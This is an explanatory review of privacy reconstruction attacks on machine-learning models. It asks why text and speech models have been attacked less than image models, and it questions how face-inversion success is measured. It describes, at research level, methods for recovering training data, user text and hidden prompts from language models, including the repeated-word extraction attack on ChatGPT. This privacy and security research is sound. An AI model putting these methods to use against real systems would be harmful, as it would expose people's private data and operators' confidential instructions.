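# Reconstruction attacks on text and speech models: why they have been studied less than attacks on image models, and what remains unknown

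## What reconstruction attacks are, and how unevenly they have been studied

A reconstruction attack is a method for recovering private data from a trained machine-learning model or from a signal the model computes. The data might be a face from the training set, a passage from someone's email, or a sentence a user has just sent to an online service.

*Privacy Leakage on DNNs*, a survey of attacks on deep neural networks by Fang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), traces research on reconstruction attacks to a 2014 study by Fredrikson and colleagues of a linear regression model that predicts doses of the drug warfarin. An attacker who knew part of a patient's record and the model's output could infer the patient's genetic markers. A year later, Fredrikson and two co-authors attacked a small face recogniser by adjusting the pixels of a grey-scale image until the model assigned it to a chosen person.

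Most later work has continued to focus on images, especially of faces. Few attacks target models that classify text, and fewer still target models that process speech, although medical notes and voice recordings can be as private as photographs. Text is vulnerable too, since large language models have reproduced passages of their training text word for word.

### What a model computes, and what an attacker can see

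A classifier is a model that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. For example, it might match a photograph to one of a thousand people or give a product review one to five stars. Its behaviour depends on many numbers called parameters, which training adjusts. For each training example, the training program computes a loss, which measures how far the model's output is from the right answer. It then computes the gradient of the loss, which is how the loss would change if each parameter increased slightly. The program adjusts the parameters slightly in the direction opposite the gradient to lower the loss, and repeats this many times to produce a working classifier.

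Anyone who has the trained model can apply the same calculation to its inputs, keeping the parameters fixed and computing how the loss would change with each pixel of an image. They can then alter the image in small steps until the model assigns it to the class they chose. Many attacks on image classifiers use this method.

For each input, a classifier computes a raw score for each class, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities, called confidence scores. The class with the highest probability is the predicted label. The model also computes intermediate vectors. A vector that represents a whole input is called an embedding. Texts with similar meanings get similar embeddings, so search systems store and compare embeddings.

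A generative model produces data, such as text or images, instead of classifying it. A language model processes and generates text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. It computes a probability for every possible next token from the tokens so far; the program picks one, appends it and repeats. Image generators, such as generative adversarial networks (GANs) and diffusion models, turn random numbers into pictures. An attacker can target a generator but can also use one as a tool, because a generator trained on public photographs captures what faces generally look like. This general information about plausible data is called the attacker's prior.

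Attacks also differ in how much access the attacker has to the model. With white-box access, which anyone who downloads an open model has, the attacker can see the model's parameters and compute gradients. With black-box access, the attacker can only send inputs and read outputs, as a customer of an online service does. *Model Inversion Attacks* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) further divides restricted access by whether the model returns full confidence scores, a hidden representation such as an embedding, or only a label, which gives the attacker the least information. *Deep Learning Model Inversion Attacks and Defenses* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) adds an intermediate "gray-box" case, in which the attacker may know the model's architecture but not its parameters.

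### Model inversion

Model inversion, in the narrow sense, is a search for an input that makes a trained model give a chosen output, in order to learn what its training data looked like. Zhou and colleagues write the search as

$$\hat{x}^{*} = \arg\min_{\hat{x}\in\mathcal{X}} \; L(f_\theta(\hat{x}),\, y) + \lambda R(\hat{x})$$

Here $f_\theta$ is the model with parameters $\theta$, $y$ is the chosen output, and $\hat{x}$ is a candidate input from the set $\mathcal{X}$ of possible inputs. "Arg min" means the candidate that makes the sum smallest.

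The first term, $L$, measures the mismatch between the model's output for the candidate and the output the attacker wants. If $y$ is "person 17", a common choice for $L$ is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to person 17. This is zero when that probability is 1 and grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. The second term, $R$, penalizes implausible inputs, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of that penalty relative to $L$.

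The penalty matters because a good match alone does not determine the image. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a size that several recent attacks reconstruct, consists of 150,528 numbers. A vast number of different settings of these will push the probability of person 17 close to one, and many of them produce no recognisable image. The 2015 face attack relied only on denoising and sharpening to keep its images plausible. Zhou and colleagues explain that on deep models, this kind of search degenerates into meaningless images that score highly. One simple $R$ adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels, which penalises speckle. Later attacks search only among the outputs of an image generator, so that every candidate resembles a face.

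If $L$ is $-\log p(y \mid \hat{x})$, $R$ is $-\log p(\hat{x})$, and $\lambda$ is 1, then by Bayes' rule the sum equals $-\log p(\hat{x} \mid y)$ plus a constant, so the search finds the most probable input given the output. The result depends on both the model and the prior $p(\hat{x})$, and a strong prior can fill in details that the model never contained.

The formula also doesn't steer the search towards a particular training example. The search usually finds a class representative, which is an input typical of the class and not a copy of any one record. How much this reveals depends on the class. A typical four-star review doesn't identify anyone, but each class in a face recogniser is one person, so a typical member of the class resembles that person.

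An attacker can also train a second model to map outputs back to inputs, which avoids a new search for every target. The attacker runs public data through the original model and trains the second model on the resulting pairs of inputs and outputs. Each reconstruction then takes a single pass through the second model.

### Attacks that start from other signals

Gradient inversion recovers training examples from the parameter updates computed on them. It is usually studied in federated learning, where clients keep their data and send only model updates to a server. In the simplest version, the update is a gradient. An attacker who sees it creates a dummy example, computes its gradient, and adjusts the example until the two gradients match. Yang and colleagues give the quantity to minimise as $\|\nabla W' - \nabla W\|^2$, the squared distance between the dummy gradient and the real one. A gradient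 has one number for every parameter, so it constrains the reconstruction far more tightly than a class label does, and the attacker aims to recover the client's actual example rather than a typical one. The attacker needs access to the server or to the connection between the client and the server.

Embedding inversion recovers an input from the vector a model produced from it. The attacker can search for a text whose embedding matches that vector, or train a decoder on pairs of texts and embeddings. The attack harms the person who submitted the text, whether or not the text was used for training. The same is true of related attacks that use a language model's answers or next-token probabilities to recover hidden prompts, which are the instructions an operator places before a user's text.

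In training-data extraction, the attacker gets a generative model to output passages it memorised in training. A model has memorised a training example when it retains details of that example beyond general patterns. The attacker has no signal to match, so they let the model write, often from a chosen opening, and try to pick out the real training text from the rest of its output. A successful attack often recovers an exact copy, which model inversion seldom does. Fang and colleagues describe the same procedure for image diffusion models, where near-identical pictures that recur across many samples indicate a memorised image.

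In membership inference, the attacker already has a record and tries to determine whether it was in the training data. The attack does not reconstruct any data, but the answer can be damaging, for instance if the training set consists of patients with one disease. Membership inference also helps with extraction, because it can separate memorized passages from invented ones. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, lists data reconstruction and membership inference as separate privacy attacks in its taxonomy.

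Researchers draw these boundaries in different places. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, found no consensus on a formal definition of data reconstruction attacks or on how to measure their quality, and offered definitions for the vision domain only. The surveys also disagree about what counts as model inversion. Fang and colleagues include training-data extraction, Yang and colleagues include gradient inversion, and Zhou and colleagues treat both as related but separate problems. Any count of attacks therefore depends on the definitions used.

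### Counting the attacks

The August 2026 version of the survey by Zhou and colleagues has a 19-entry table of representative attacks on image classifiers and face-embedding models. Its table for text and multimodal models includes two attacks on text classifiers. The survey does not include audio as a domain. The other two surveys show a similar pattern.

| Survey | Attacks on image models | Attacks on text classifiers | Attacks on speech or audio models |
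|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | 19 in the main image table | 2 | 0 |
| Fang and colleagues | 21 in the table of visual tasks | 3 | 0 |
| Yang and colleagues | 16 entries on attacks with generative models alone | 1 | 1 |

The table has 23 rows but covers 21 methods, because two methods appear twice, once for white-box and once for black-box access.

The surveys by Zhou and colleagues and by Fang and colleagues list 26 image attacks between them, 14 of which appear in both. They share only one attack on text classifiers, by Parikh and colleagues, which recovers a canary, an artificial secret placed in training data to measure whether the model memorises it. Zhou and colleagues also list a preprint called Text Revealer, the only text-classifier attack that Yang and colleagues review, and Fang and colleagues list two workshop papers by Elmahdy and co-authors. The three surveys therefore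 cover four text-classifier attacks in total. Since the lists overlap so much less on text classifiers than on images, each survey has probably missed some text-classifier attacks. A thorough search would likely find more than four, but it would have to find many more to match the number of image attacks.

Text in general has received more attention than text classifiers. The text and multimodal table in Zhou and colleagues has 18 rows, nearly as many as the image table. Five of these concern visual or face data, and four of the five recover images. Of the 13 attacks that recover text, six start from embeddings and four target hidden prompts. One reconstructs training text from the intermediate values that computers exchange while jointly training a language model, and the other two are the attacks on classifiers. So ten of the 13 recover something that a person or company fed into a model,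 and only three target training data. Even models of graphs, which represent relations such as friendships, have eight rows, four times as many as text classifiers.

If extraction is included, Fang and colleagues describe 20 attacks in their section on text: eight that extract training text from generative language models, five on embeddings, four on hidden prompts and three on classifiers. Their image table lists 21, although they discuss more image attacks elsewhere. They note that the image and graph models under attack are mostly classifiers, while attacks on text generally target models that generate or represent language. Researchers have paid attention to text, but they have neglected text classifiers and hardly studied speech.

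The field's shared datasets, measures and benchmarks are also mostly for images. Of the 13 datasets that Yang and colleagues list as common in this research, 12 contain images, one contains bank-marketing records, and none contains text or audio. Eight of their nine measures of success are defined for images. The benchmark by Wen and colleagues is for vision, and so is MIBench, a toolbox that Zhou and colleagues recommend for testing attacks and defences under the same conditions. A newcomer who wants to improve on a published image attack can therefore find a target model, a dataset and a score to beat. More text data is available than the list of 13 suggests. Zhou and colleagues name six families of text datasets, including a collection of about two million clinical notes, but there is no comparable benchmark for text.

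All these figures count papers that someone judged representative, and that judgment can bias the counts. Fang and colleagues are unusually open about how they chose theirs. They gave priority to a list of leading venues and, among preprints, to those with more than 20 citations, which favours a busy subfield over a sparse one. The venues include three computer-vision conferences and three on language processing, but neither Interspeech nor ICASSP, where much speech research appears. None of their search terms mentions speech or audio. They could still have found audio papers, because they admitted preprints that apply model inversion to new kinds of data and searched general databases such as Google Scholar. The zero for audio in their row is therefore partly, but probably not entirely, a result of where they looked.

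Yang and colleagues did include audio as a category but found only one study for it, an attack by Pizzi and colleagues that inverts a speech recogniser by working through overlapping chunks of sound. Membership inference was applied to speech earlier than the surveys might suggest. *Membership Inference Attacks against Large Audio Language Models* (2026) cites a 2022 Interspeech paper on such attacks against self-supervised speech models, which learn from recordings without labels. Some privacy research on speech models therefore appears at conferences that the surveys don't usually cover, and it includes work on membership inference, a weaker kind of attack than reconstruction.

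Researchers usually don't publish attacks that fail, so a short list of published attacks on text classifiers could mean either that few people tried or that many tried and failed.

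## Three explanations of the imbalance

Researchers may have published few attacks on text and speech classifiers because such attacks are hard, because they were studying the same leak under another name, or because their habits and tools suited images. No study has tested these explanations directly, for instance by asking researchers why they chose images or by collecting failed attempts. The case for each rests on technical results and publication patterns, and all three could be partly true.

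### Text and speech are harder to attack

Attacks on image classifiers rely on small changes to pixels, but text doesn't allow small changes. Tokens are numbered arbitrarily, so token 4,001 need not resemble token 4,000. The model does replace each token with a vector from a fixed table, and an attacker can compute gradients for those vectors. However, almost all possible vectors correspond to no token. The attacker may follow the gradient to a set of vectors that gives the right output, but the nearest tokens may give a different one.

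The number of possible texts matters less than one might expect. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about $10^{94}$ sequences of 20 tokens, and the number grows exponentially with length, as Fang and colleagues point out. But there are vastly more possible colour images of 224 by 224 pixels. Attackers can still reconstruct images because they can use the gradient to adjust all 150,528 pixel values at once. An attacker who has to swap whole tokens gets much weaker guidance from the gradient.

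Qu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) write in *Prompt Inversion Attack against Collaborative Inference of Large Language Models* that image methods do not carry over to text because words are discrete, which makes language harder to invert. They study collaborative inference, in which several computers each run some of a language model's layers and pass the intermediate vectors, or activations, to the next. A dishonest participant could try to recover a user's prompt from the activations.

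Qu and colleagues largely attribute how little the privacy risks of collaborative inference had been studied to a second obstacle. In a deep language model, many different input vectors lead to similar activations, and most of those inputs correspond to meaningless text. Published explanations of why an attack on text went unstudied are rare, but this one is a remark in an abstract, and they offer no evidence for it. Their attack recovered 88.4% of the tokens in a test where the best earlier method recovered 22.8%, so the obstacle hindered older methods but could be overcome.

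Apart from the difficulty, a successful attack on a text classifier might reveal little, because a class such as "positive review" does not identify anyone, unlike a class in a face recogniser. The tables by Zhou and colleagues reflect this difference, listing the recovered information as an "identity prototype" for many image attacks but as "label-representative templates" for Text Revealer.

The discreteness of text would make attacks fail, whereas uninformative classes would make even a successful attack pointless. Uninformative classes are not specific to text models. An image classifier that separates ships from lorries has them too, while a text model that attributes documents to their authors has one class per person. If uninformative classes explain the shortage of attacks, authorship models should be as useful to attack as face recognisers, and object classifiers should be as poor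 a target as sentiment classifiers.

Neither half of the argument fits speech well. A sound recording is a series of numbers that can change slightly, as pixels can. At the common rate of 16,000 samples a second, ten seconds of speech is 160,000 numbers, about as many as in the colour image above. A speaker recogniser, which identifies who is talking, also has one class per person. *Adversarial Attacks in Multimodal Systems* (Kapoor, Pradhan and colleagues, 2025) lists only one inversion attack on audio, by Pizzi and colleagues, and it targets a speaker recogniser. The argument is more plausible for models that transcribe speech. Many voices can produce the same transcript, so the output carries little information about the voice.

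Attacks on graph models partly test the role of discreteness, because a link between two items either exists or doesn't. In *On Strengthening and Defending Graph Reconstruction Attack with Markov Chain Approximation*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2023) tried to recover the links a graph model was trained on. During the search, they let each possible link take any value between 0 and 1, much as someone attacking a text model might blend several tokens.

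One of their targets was a model trained on Cora, a network of 2,708 documents linked by citations. They measured how often an attack ranks a real link above an unlinked pair, so random guessing scores 0.5. Their attack scored 0.904, but guessing from the documents' topic labels already scored 0.815, because documents on the same topic tend to cite each other. A link also has only two possible values, while a token has tens of thousands. Graphs show that discreteness does not always stop an attack, but they are an easier case than text.

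If difficulty explains the imbalance, image methods should do clearly worse on text than on images when the attacker has equal access and an equally good prior. The gap should narrow when the attacker sees a richer signal than a label, such as activations. Many researchers should also have tried and failed to attack text classifiers, though few of these failures would have been published.

### The leak in text was studied under another name

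An attacker has to work backwards from a text classifier's labels or scores to get any text, but can sample text directly from a language model. Training also rewards language models for memorising. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020) explain that the loss would be lowest if the model memorised which token follows each sequence of tokens in its training data. They sampled text from GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, and recovered hundreds of training passages word for word, some with names and phone numbers.

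Researchers who wanted to show that models leak private text therefore had good reason to ignore classifiers. Both attacks on text classifiers in the table by Zhou and colleagues need white-box access, and one yields only templates. The attack on GPT-2 needed only black-box access and produced a real person's contact details. Carlini and colleagues similarly write that inverting a face recogniser might give a fuzzy picture of someone, whereas extraction is more dangerous because it can recover exact passwords or social security numbers.

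The timing fits this explanation. Of the 19 image attacks in the main table by Zhou and colleagues, 16 date from 2021 or later, after the GPT-2 paper appeared in December 2020. Research on extraction grew in the same period. *Training Data Extraction From Pre-trained Language Models* (Ishihara, 2023) reviews more than 100 papers, mainly chosen from those that cite Carlini and colleagues. The gap between image and text classifiers therefore widened while many text privacy researchers were studying extraction. But this evidence is circumstantial, since image generators also improved and spread in those years.

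### Whether extraction is a form of inversion

If extraction counts as model inversion, researchers have not neglected the inversion of text models in general. Specialists disagree on whether it does.

In their survey, Zhou and colleagues say that extraction "differs in kind" from inversion because the attacker samples memorised strings from the model rather than working back from an observed signal. Wang and Luan (2026) make much the same distinction in *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era*, where they describe inversion as solving an optimisation problem and extraction as relying on repeated queries to a generative model.

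Fang and colleagues do count extraction as inversion. They define inversion as any method that uses a trained model, with or without prior knowledge, to recover private information about its training data. They include an attack that made ChatGPT output training data by asking it to repeat a word many times. The 2023 graph paper also presents the GPT-2 extraction as pioneering work on inverting text models, although Zhanke Zhou is the first author of both that paper and the survey that now separates extraction from inversion.

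Others treat extraction as a borderline case or classify it differently. Kapoor and colleagues reported seeing no inversion attacks that target text alone, but added that the GPT-2 attack "blurs the lines" between inversion and membership inference. They apparently missed the attacks on text classifiers from 2022, which suggests that specialists can easily overlook this small literature. *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (2025) classifies recovering training data as model extraction, which usually means copying a model's behaviour.

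Part of the disagreement is about whether to sort attacks by their procedure or by their result. Sorting by procedure is less clear-cut than it sounds, because Carlini and colleagues define extractable text through an optimisation problem. A string $s$ of $N$ tokens is extractable if some opening $c$ exists for which

$$s = \arg\max_{s' :\, |s'| = N} f_\theta(s' \mid c)$$

Here $f_\theta(s' \mid c)$ is the probability that the model assigns to $s'$ as a continuation of $c$. The formula requires $s$ to be the most probable continuation of its length. Checking every continuation is infeasible for long strings, so Carlini and colleagues sample from the model instead.

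An attack from 2019 did carry out such a search. According to Fang and colleagues, it adapted Dijkstra's algorithm, which finds shortest paths, to look for the sequence with the lowest perplexity. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is under the model, averaged over its tokens. Carlini and colleagues class this attack as extraction, but it solves an optimisation problem, which is what Wang and Luan say inversion does.

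Sorting attacks by result has also become harder. Carlini and colleagues wrote that extraction aims at exact copies and inversion at representative examples. Ishihara argues that this difference has shrunk because some researchers now count near-copies as memorised. Under one definition, an output counts as memorised if it scores above 0.75 against the training text on BLEU, a measure of overlap in wording.

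*Data Reconstruction* (2024) applies one standard to both kinds of attack. It compares the attack's code with the Kolmogorov complexity of the recovered data, the length of the shortest program that could produce that data. If the data is far more complex than the code, the code could not have produced it without information from the model. The paper applies this test to the attack on GPT-2, attacks on image generators and the reconstruction of training images from two-class classifiers. An attacker who uses a large pretrained image generator would presumably have to count it as part of the code, since it also supplies detail.

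Extracting text from generative models can't always replace research on classifiers, even though the leak matters more than the method to someone whose private text has leaked. A hospital might train a classifier on clinical notes without training a model that writes notes. Samples from GPT-2 would reveal nothing about those notes, so researchers would still have to attack the classifier to find out what it leaks.

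The same limit applies to speech, because speaker recognisers and transcription models do not output speech. Speech privacy researchers may have concentrated on membership inference instead. Kapoor and colleagues list three such attacks on audio models, targeting speech recognition, speaker recognition and self-supervised speech models, but only one inversion attack.

If this explanation is right, most of the imbalance between images and text should disappear when extraction attacks are counted, as it nearly does in the survey by Fang and colleagues. Attacks on text classifiers should still be scarce, and this should matter most where no generative model has been trained on the same data.

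### Habit and tools

Researchers also had practical reasons to keep working on images. Computer-vision researchers were inverting image networks to see what the networks responded to before anyone used the technique to attack privacy. Zhou and colleagues identify this earlier work as the basis for later attacks. Reconstructed faces are also persuasive evidence, because readers can compare them with photographs of the people and judge the likeness.

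From 2020, attackers used image generators to attack deep networks, on which direct pixel search had failed. Of the 19 image attacks in the main table by Zhou and colleagues, 16 use a GAN or a diffusion model, and eight of these use a generator that was already trained. This weakens the argument that text and speech models have been studied less because they are harder to attack, since deep image classifiers were also hard to attack until generators became available from another field. Attacks on text classifiers may look harder partly because few people have tried to build comparable tools for them.

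Researchers who attack image models also share an evaluation method. They train a second classifier on the same private photographs and check whether it assigns each reconstruction to the right person. *Re-Thinking Model Inversion Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks* (Nguyen et al., 2023) reports an 11.8% improvement in accuracy on "the standard CelebA benchmark", which uses a public collection of celebrity photographs. This brought accuracy above 90% for the first time. Fang and colleagues have since released a toolbox of existing attacks and defences, which makes it easier to test a new method against old ones.

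Some researchers draw general conclusions about privacy from tests on images alone. In *Privacy Attack in Federated Learning is Not Easy*, Zhu, Huang and Xie (2024) tried to reconstruct images with nine attacks and concluded that none could effectively breach clients' private data under realistic conditions. That may also be true for text or speech, but tests on images cannot establish it.

Dibbo's 2023 review of research on model inversion makes a similar assumption, describing reconstruction as applicable to image data. Yet Dibbo also suggested that text or speech might be "even more vulnerable and consequential". This was conjecture, and Fang and colleagues note that the studies Dibbo covered largely concerned tables and images. But if text and speech were more vulnerable than images, technical difficulty could hardly explain why so few people had attacked them.

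The habit explanation has weaknesses too. Attackers on text have had a good generator since GPT-2 became public in 2019, and Text Revealer used it as a prior. Readers can also compare two sentences as easily as two faces. If tools made the difference, text attackers probably lacked a standard target model with an agreed dataset and score. Research on graphs supports this reading. Graph attackers test on common datasets such as Cora and compare their results with earlier methods, which may help explain why graph models have attracted more attacks than text classifiers, even though nobody can judge a recovered citation network at a glance.

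In their survey, Kapoor and colleagues found no noteworthy inversion attacks on video models, even though video consists of continuous numbers and often shows faces. Discreteness cannot explain this gap, but the computation needed to process video might, as might a lack of suitable generators and benchmarks. The finding is weak evidence, though, because the survey also missed attacks on text classifiers.

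If researchers' habits and tools explain the imbalance, the number of attacks on each type of data should depend more on the availability of generators and benchmarks than on how sensitive the data is. Researchers who adapt an image method to text or speech should succeed fairly often if their tools are as good as those for images, and the number of attacks should rise once a shared benchmark exists.

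### Questions that separate the explanations

The three causes can reinforce one another. If early attacks on text classifiers failed for technical reasons, researchers had little reason to build a benchmark, and without one they would be slower to notice when better methods made such attacks feasible. Success with extraction would have drawn still more people away. Publication counts alone cannot show how much each cause contributed, but experiments can answer narrower questions:

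- **How much of a reconstructed face comes from the model under attack?** If the attacker's generator supplies most of the detail, image classifiers leak less than the number of papers suggests, and text classifiers may not be unusually safe.
- **How much text can an attacker recover with the same access that image attackers have?** Consistently poor results, even with a strong language model as the prior, would support the argument from difficulty. Good results would point to habit or to the appeal of extraction.
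- **Do text classifiers retain private details that have nothing to do with their classes?** A model might memorise a phone number in a review it learned to label "positive". If attackers can recover such details, uninformative classes offer little protection.
- **Do language models output the kinds of private text on which classifiers train?** If they do, extraction has covered much of the same risk. If they mostly repeat public web pages, the risk from classifiers trained on medical notes or private messages remains largely unmeasured.
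- **How well does inversion work on speaker recognisers?** They take continuous input, have one class per person and do not output speech that an attacker could extract. If attacks succeed easily, habit becomes the likeliest reason for their scarcity. If attacks fail despite good tools, speech must be hard to reconstruct for some reason other than discreteness.

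## What attacks on image models actually recover

Papers on attacks against face recognisers often report success rates above 90%, which makes text classifiers look unusually safe. An attack usually counts as successful if a second classifier assigns the reconstructed face to the right person. If that classifier accepts faces that look nothing like the person, image models leak less than the reported rates suggest, and the gap between image and text models matters less.

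### From pixels to image generators

In *Model Inversion Attacks that Exploit Confidence Information and Basic Countermeasures*, Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart (2015) attacked three face recognisers trained on seven photographs of each of 40 people. The attack started from a blank image of about 10,000 pixels and used gradient descent to raise the model's confidence that the image showed the chosen person.

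To check the results, they asked workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to match each reconstruction to one of five photographs or say that the person was missing. For the simplest model, workers answered correctly 75% of the time. When the person was present, they picked the right photograph up to 87% of the time. Guessing would have succeeded less than 20% of the time. The model had not trained on the photograph of the target that workers saw, so the test measured whether the reconstruction resembled the person, not whether it copied a training photograph.

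The simplest model has one weight per pixel for each person. Each training step adds a small multiple of a training photograph to these weights, positive for photographs of that person and negative for photographs of others. The weights gradually form a rough picture of what distinguishes the person, and the attack copies this picture onto the blank image by following the gradient. Models with hidden layers don't store such a picture in one place. The attack produced only a faint outline of a face from a model with one hidden layer, and a blurry image from a model with two. Both recognised people more accurately than the simplest model.

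*The Secret Revealer* (2019) introduced an attack on deep neural networks that uses a GAN trained on public images. The GAN's generator $G$ turns a vector of random numbers $z$ into an image, and its discriminator $D$ scores how real an image looks. With $p_\theta(y \mid G(z))$ as the probability that the target model assigns to person $y$, the attack searches for

$$z^{*} = \arg\min_{z}\; -D(G(z)) - \lambda \log p_\theta(y \mid G(z))$$

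The first term favours realistic images, and the second, weighted by $\lambda$, favours images that the target model assigns to the chosen person.

A search over pixels can raise the score by adding speckle, but a search over $z$ can only move between images the generator can produce, so it changes features such as the hair or the shape of the jaw. Zhou and colleagues describe the generator as a filter that removes from the gradient any change to the pixels that no change in $z$ could produce. The search also adjusts far fewer numbers, typically a few hundred.

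Some later attacks improved on this by training the generator with the target model's predictions on public photographs, so that it learned which features the model associates with each person. In *Variational Model Inversion Attacks*, Wang, Fu and colleagues (2022) also improved on it by searching for a range of likely images of each class instead of a single best one, and tested their method on faces and chest X-rays.

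In the standard tests, the generator is trained on photographs of people who aren't in the private dataset, so it can't have memorized a target's face. It can still add details of its own, and Zhou and colleagues list realistic images that don't represent the private training data among the recurring failures of these attacks.

### Whether the faces look like the right people

Ho, Koh and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Model Inversion Evaluation*, tested the usual measure of success on 27 attack setups covering five attacks, four defences and nine target models. They gave Gemini 2.0, a general-purpose Google model that accepts images, each reconstruction along with four real photographs of the target person, and asked it whether the reconstruction showed the same person.

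In one setup, the target model recognised 530 people from FaceScrub, a collection of face photographs. Ho and colleagues gave the reconstructions that did not resemble the target person to the usual second classifier, which classified 89.04% of them as that person. As a control, they took the same number of photographs of unrelated people and assigned each a random name from the 530. The classifier matched only 0.94% of these to the assigned name.

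The difference arises because the attack changes each image to raise the target model's score. That score depends partly on patterns that people don't use to recognise a face, so an attack can raise it by adding those patterns without getting the face right. The second classifier was trained on the same photographs for the same task and tends to respond to the same patterns, so it also gives the image a high score. Nobody altered the unrelated photographs to raise any model's score, so they would contain such patterns only by chance.

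A Type I adversarial example is an image that looks clearly different from the original to a person but that a classifier puts in the same class. (In the more familiar Type II examples, changes too small to notice make a classifier give the wrong answer.) Ho and colleagues show that false positives in model inversion meet the formal definition of Type I examples, but this follows almost directly from what a false positive is. The images also fool a second classifier, which is better evidence.

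Their tests of defences support the same explanation. Earlier research found that adversarial patterns carry over between networks more easily when the networks have skip connections, which let signals bypass some layers. After they removed some skip connections from one target model, the second classifier accepted 40.70% of the faces that did not resemble the target, down from 82.71%. Gemini's estimate of the success rate fell much less, from 28.68% to 19.46%.

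The control may exaggerate the effect, though. The second classifier assigns every face to one of 530 people, so it will accept a face that looks more like the target than like the other 529, even if nobody would mistake it for the target. A random stranger usually lacks this partial resemblance. Some of the accepted faces may therefore contain real information about the target, such as approximate age or hair colour. Photographs of lookalikes would have been a stricter control.

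Gemini's success rates across the setups ranged from 1.56% to 79.93%. The table gives examples for four attacks that search with image generators. LOMMA is the 2023 attack by Nguyen and colleagues. FFHQ is a collection of ordinary face photographs from Flickr.

| Attack | Private dataset | Images used to train the generator | Success rate, usual classifier | Success rate, Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
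| PPA | FaceScrub | FFHQ | 91.39% | 28.37% |
| IF-GMI | FaceScrub | FFHQ | 95.85% | 34.46% |
| IF-GMI | FaceScrub | Faces in works of art | 72.50% | 1.56% |
| PLG-MI | CelebA | Other people in CelebA | 98.73% | 73.73% |
| PLG-MI | CelebA | FFHQ | 88.67% | 48.47% |
| LOMMA | CelebA | Other people in CelebA | 90.13% | 79.93% |
| LOMMA | CelebA | FFHQ | 63.07% | 55.27% |

The three FaceScrub rows concern the same type of target network, ResNet18, and the four CelebA rows concern another, VGG16.

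Gemini also makes mistakes. Ho and colleagues asked four people to judge each of 300 reconstructions and kept the 215 on which at least three of them agreed. Gemini accepted 22.88% of the reconstructions that people had rejected. In another comparison with human judgment, this error rate was 15.13% for Gemini and 43.70% for the usual classifier. The usual classifier is clearly worse, but 43.70% is far below 89.04%, so the size of the problem depends on the setup and on who judges the faces.

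These errors matter most where the success rate is low. If Gemini wrongly accepted 15% to 23% of bad reconstructions in the first row of the table, the true success rate would be roughly 8% to 17% rather than 28%. But Gemini's error rate must vary between setups, because it accepted only 1.56% of all faces from the generator trained on art.

Wen and colleagues also criticise the usual measure. They used the 2015 pixel attack to produce images that look like random noise, but an evaluation classifier assigned them to the intended classes with confidence above 0.9.

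### Solving for the training examples

The attacks above search for an image that the model gives a chosen label. In *Reconstructing Training Data from Trained Neural Networks* (2022), Haim, Yehudai and colleagues instead searched for a set of training examples that would account for the model's parameters.

They attacked classifiers with two classes. Earlier theoretical work had shown that if certain networks train for long enough, their parameters approach a solution of the following equation, apart from their overall scale:

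$$\theta = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \lambda_i\, y_i\, \nabla_\theta \Phi(\theta; x_i)$$

Here $\theta$ is the list of parameters, and $\Phi(\theta; x_i)$ is the network's output for training example $x_i$. The output is positive for one class and negative for the other. The correct class $y_i$ is 1 or −1, and $\lambda_i$ is a non-negative coefficient. $\nabla_\theta \Phi$ is the gradient of the output, not of the loss. By this equation, the parameters are a weighted sum of contributions from individual training examples. In a model with a single layer of weights, each contribution is the example itself, so the weights are a combination of training images, much as in the simplest face recogniser from 2015.

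Only examples on the margin, the ones closest to the boundary between the classes, can have a weight above zero. The attack can't recover the others because they don't affect the sum.

The attacker knows $\theta$ but not the examples or their weights. They start with random images and weights, then use gradient descent to adjust both so that the sum moves closer to $\theta$. They don't need to know exactly how many training examples there were, since surplus candidates can have a weight of zero. The equation can determine many images at once because it must hold for every parameter. In one test, the network had about 4.1 million parameters, and its 500 small colour training images contained about 1.5 million pixel values.

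That network only distinguished animals from vehicles, yet Haim and colleagues recovered dozens of its training images, with some noise. Ordinary model inversion on the same kind of network gave only blurry class representatives. The recovered images weaken the argument that classifiers are safe when their classes reveal nothing about individuals, because the parameters can still contain enough information to reconstruct particular training images.

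However, the test conditions favoured the attacker. The network trained for a million passes over the 500 images, starting from unusually small values in its first layer. Reconstruction became harder with more training images, and the attack had difficulty with convolutional networks, a standard design for image models. Haim and colleagues also identified their best reconstructions by comparing them with the real training images, which an attacker would not have.

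*Deconstructing Data Reconstruction* (2023) extended the attack to models with more than two classes and to other ways of training, but only for images of up to 32 by 32 pixels. When Wen and colleagues tried the original attack on a deep convolutional network trained on faces, the reconstructions had an average structural similarity of at most 0.047 to the closest training images, on a scale where identical images score 1.

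Haim and colleagues acknowledged that their equation might have more than one solution. Refael, Smorodinsky and colleagues (2025), in *No Prior, No Leakage*, proved that an attacker with no prior knowledge of the data can face infinitely many solutions. To see why, take a training example $x$ with weight $\lambda$ and replace it with two points, $x+v$ and $x-v$, each with half the weight. If the same neurons are active for all three points, then

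$$\frac{\lambda}{2}\nabla_\theta \Phi(\theta; x+v) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\nabla_\theta \Phi(\theta; x-v) = \lambda \nabla_\theta \Phi(\theta; x)$$

The new set accounts for the parameters just as well, although neither new point was in the training data. An attacker could similarly find a single point that replaces two real examples.

In a two-layer network, the false points can be arbitrarily far from the real data if the training examples don't vary in every direction. Suppose one corner pixel is zero in every training image. The first layer's weights are sums of training images, so they are also zero at that pixel, and the pixel has no effect on the network's output. One false image could then have a value of a million at that pixel and the other minus a million. No real picture has such values, so an attacker who knows the valid range can reject both. Haim and colleagues used this range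 in their attack by penalising pixel values outside it.

Refael and colleagues then shifted all the training pixels by 0.5 without telling the attacker, and the attack recovered only vague features of a few images. With a shift of 5, it failed completely. On artificial data, searches with different starting points matched the parameters about equally well but differed greatly in how close they came to the real examples. A good match therefore doesn't prove that a reconstruction is genuine.

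The proof shows that the parameters alone don't identify the training set. This offers limited reassurance for ordinary image models, because attackers know the range of valid pixel values. Refael and colleagues suggest shifting the training data by a secret amount as a defence, but they accept that an attacker might be able to work out the shift from the model.

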